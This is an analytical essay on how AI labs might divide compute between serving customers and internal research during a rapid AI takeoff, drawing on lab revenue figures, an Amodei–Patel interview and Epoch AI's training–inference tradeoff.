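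Revenue per chip-hour varies widely between uses. Anthropic's compute for customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it paid $1.10 to $2 for each H100e-hour, an average hour of customer inference brought in between $7 and $13. At OpenAI in 2025, compute cost 67 cents per dollar of revenue, so an hour that cost $2 brought in only about $3. An hour spent serving free users brought in almost nothing directly. Under the rule, a lab would therefore take chips from free users before businesses, and OpenAI would divert chips more readily than Anthropic.

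A lab can also rent chips for its researchers instead of diverting them from customers. SpaceX charged Anthropic $4.50 to $6 per H100e-hour, less than those chips could earn from Anthropic's average customer. Renting was therefore cheaper than diversion, which helps explain why Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. If serving costs rose to 35 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, near the top of the plausible range, an H100e-hour of customer inference earned only $3 to $6, and the two options were much closer in cost. Diversion makes the most sense when a lab can't rent more chips soon enough or at a tolerable price.

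Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argued in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that labs don't put all their compute into training because without revenue they "couldn't raise money" or make deals for the next year's compute. He said a lab that served customers and never trained another model would also fail, because it would soon fall behind.

Amodei's example is a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half goes to serving customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half goes to training, which leaves a profit of $50 billion, ignoring salaries and other costs. Raising training's share to 70% would increase training compute by only 40%. Because returns to research are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending yields a similar gain, Amodei thinks the additional $20 billion might be better spent on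 serving customers or paying engineers.

A small calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let *V* be the value of doubling research compute and *S* the value of doubling customer compute, including its effect on funding. If both have logarithmic returns, the lab does best with this split:

research share = *V* ÷ (*V* + *S*)

When *V* and *S* are equal, research gets half the compute. If takeoff doubles the value of research, its share rises to 67%. If research becomes ten times as valuable, it gets 91%, leaving 9% for customers. Logarithmic returns explain why a lab wouldn't normally give all its compute to either use, but they don't justify a split near 50% once AI makes research much more valuable.

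Patel objected that Amodei was treating 50% as a constant, when fast progress should justify a larger share for research and lower profits. Amodei replied that the figure was only illustrative and would vary, but he did not say how much it should vary in a takeoff, when each improvement might also make the next one easier to find.

Amodei also said that a lab doesn't fully control its split, because it orders compute a year or two before it knows how much customers will want. If demand is higher than expected, customers take compute from research and the lab makes a profit. If demand is lower, researchers get more chips and the lab loses money. This describes an ordinary year well, but the split is still partly a choice. A lab can refuse customers, as Anthropic did with its peak-hour limits, or forgo sales on new chips, as Microsoft did at a small cost to Azure.

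### What the training–inference argument covers

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil seems to offer a simpler rule, which is to use about as much compute for training as for inference. Erdil starts from the fact that a developer can reach the same performance with different mixes of the two. More training can make a smaller model as good as a larger one, and the smaller model takes less compute to run. More compute at the time of use, such as for longer reasoning, can make up for less training.

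Suppose ten times as much training allows a tenth as much inference at the same quality. A lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 and 10, reducing its total from 101 to 20. More generally, if a lab can save α factors of ten in inference by spending β more factors of ten on training, the cheapest split is:

training share = α ÷ (α + β)

Equal rates give an even split. If one factor of ten in training saves two in inference, training should get two-thirds.

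The rule minimizes the cost of giving customers a certain quality of service. It covers only the compute that trains the model they use, and it assumes the lab knows how much customers will use that model. It leaves out most experiments, unreleased models and AI workers doing research, so a lab can't use it to decide how many customers to give up for faster progress. For OpenAI in 2024, the comparison is between a little under $500 million of final training runs and about $2 billion of inference, a ratio of about one to four. This is consistent with Erdil's expectation that neither would exceed the other by a factor of ten.

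A lab could also use Erdil's tradeoff to free compute for diversion while keeping its customers and revenue. A later Epoch AI analysis by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu includes distillation among the methods that use more training to reduce inference. A lab that spends $500 million on training and $2 billion on inference might double the first and halve the second, freeing $1 billion of customer compute for an additional $500 million. This takes time, so a lab that expected a takeoff would do well to prepare efficient versions of its models beforehand.

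### Keeping the best models or selling them

Some people expect labs to keep their best AI for themselves once it can do research. Patel put to Amodei the case that if other companies are slow to adopt AI workers as capable as human geniuses, the lab that owns them can use them to improve AI, where gains compound. A lab also has to worry about rivals doing the same. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its competitors if it fails to "close the loop", which would make internal research more important than any single quarter's sales.

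Others expect sales to continue because the revenue pays for the chips. Amodei thinks AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" could arrive within one to three years but is much less sure how soon it would bring in trillions of dollars. He said a lab that ordered compute for 2027 on the assumption of $1 trillion in revenue would go bankrupt if it earned $800 billion. A lab that kept its best models to itself would take a similar risk with less revenue.

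The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A lab can withhold its newest model and still serve customers with older ones on the same number of chips, as the leading company does in AI 2027. That protects its research lead without freeing much compute. But a lab that withholds its best model loses revenue when rivals release theirs. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' in practical use. Patel suggested that a lab that stopped training new models would have about two months of profit before its margins disappeared. The same might happen to a lab that trained new models but didn't sell them.

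Which side is right about compute probably depends on how long takeoff lasts. In the first half of 2026, customers used about 27% of Anthropic's compute. Moving half of that to research would increase research compute by 18%. If takeoff would take three months without the extra compute, the move would shorten it by two weeks at best. At third-quarter sales, it would also cost Anthropic about $7 billion in revenue.

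The lost revenue is only 5% of the company's September cash and about 0.5% of its value at the share sale. Not counting customers who never returned, the revenue would be worth giving up if finishing two weeks earlier raised the company's expected value by more than 0.5%, which it might easily do in a close race with another lab. The revenue couldn't buy much research in time, because new chips ordered at the start would mostly arrive too late. The case for internal use is strong here, even though the gain is modest.

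If takeoff lasts two years, diverting half of customer compute throughout would cost Anthropic $68 billion in revenue, even if sales stopped growing. The diverted compute would be worth only about $10 billion at Anthropic's serving costs, so the lost revenue could have bought nearly seven times as much at the same prices. Even if a rush by every lab tripled the price of chips, continuing to serve customers would fund more than twice as much research compute as diversion would provide, though some of it would arrive late.

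The dividing line is roughly the time it takes to turn revenue into working chips. Amodei put that at a year or two for new data centers. Renting chips short-term is faster, but the supply would run out quickly if several labs were in a takeoff at once. A lab might sensibly divert compute in the first months, then serve more customers again as new chips arrived. It would need to treat its customers well enough at the start that they came back.

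Outside money could change this comparison. Diverting half of its customer compute would lose Anthropic $34 billion a year. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it could replace one year's loss by selling new shares worth 2.3% of the company. If the valuation fell by two-thirds, it would need to sell about 7%. Labs that investors believe in can raise sums of this size. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, a few months before Anthropic's share sale, according to CBS News.

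A listed company has to publish its revenue every quarter, so a large diversion would soon become public. Anthropic would then have to show investors enough of its research progress to justify the lost revenue, but it might want to keep that progress secret from rivals.

A government could replace a lab's lost revenue by paying for research capacity. Or it could guarantee the lab's leases, much as Broadcom does, and pay nothing unless the lab defaulted. The government would probably want some control over the models in return, and an agreement of that size would be hard to negotiate in a few months. Anthropic's reserves could cover about 16 months, which would be enough for a short takeoff. Government support would matter more in a longer takeoff, or for a lab like OpenAI that needs outside money from the start.
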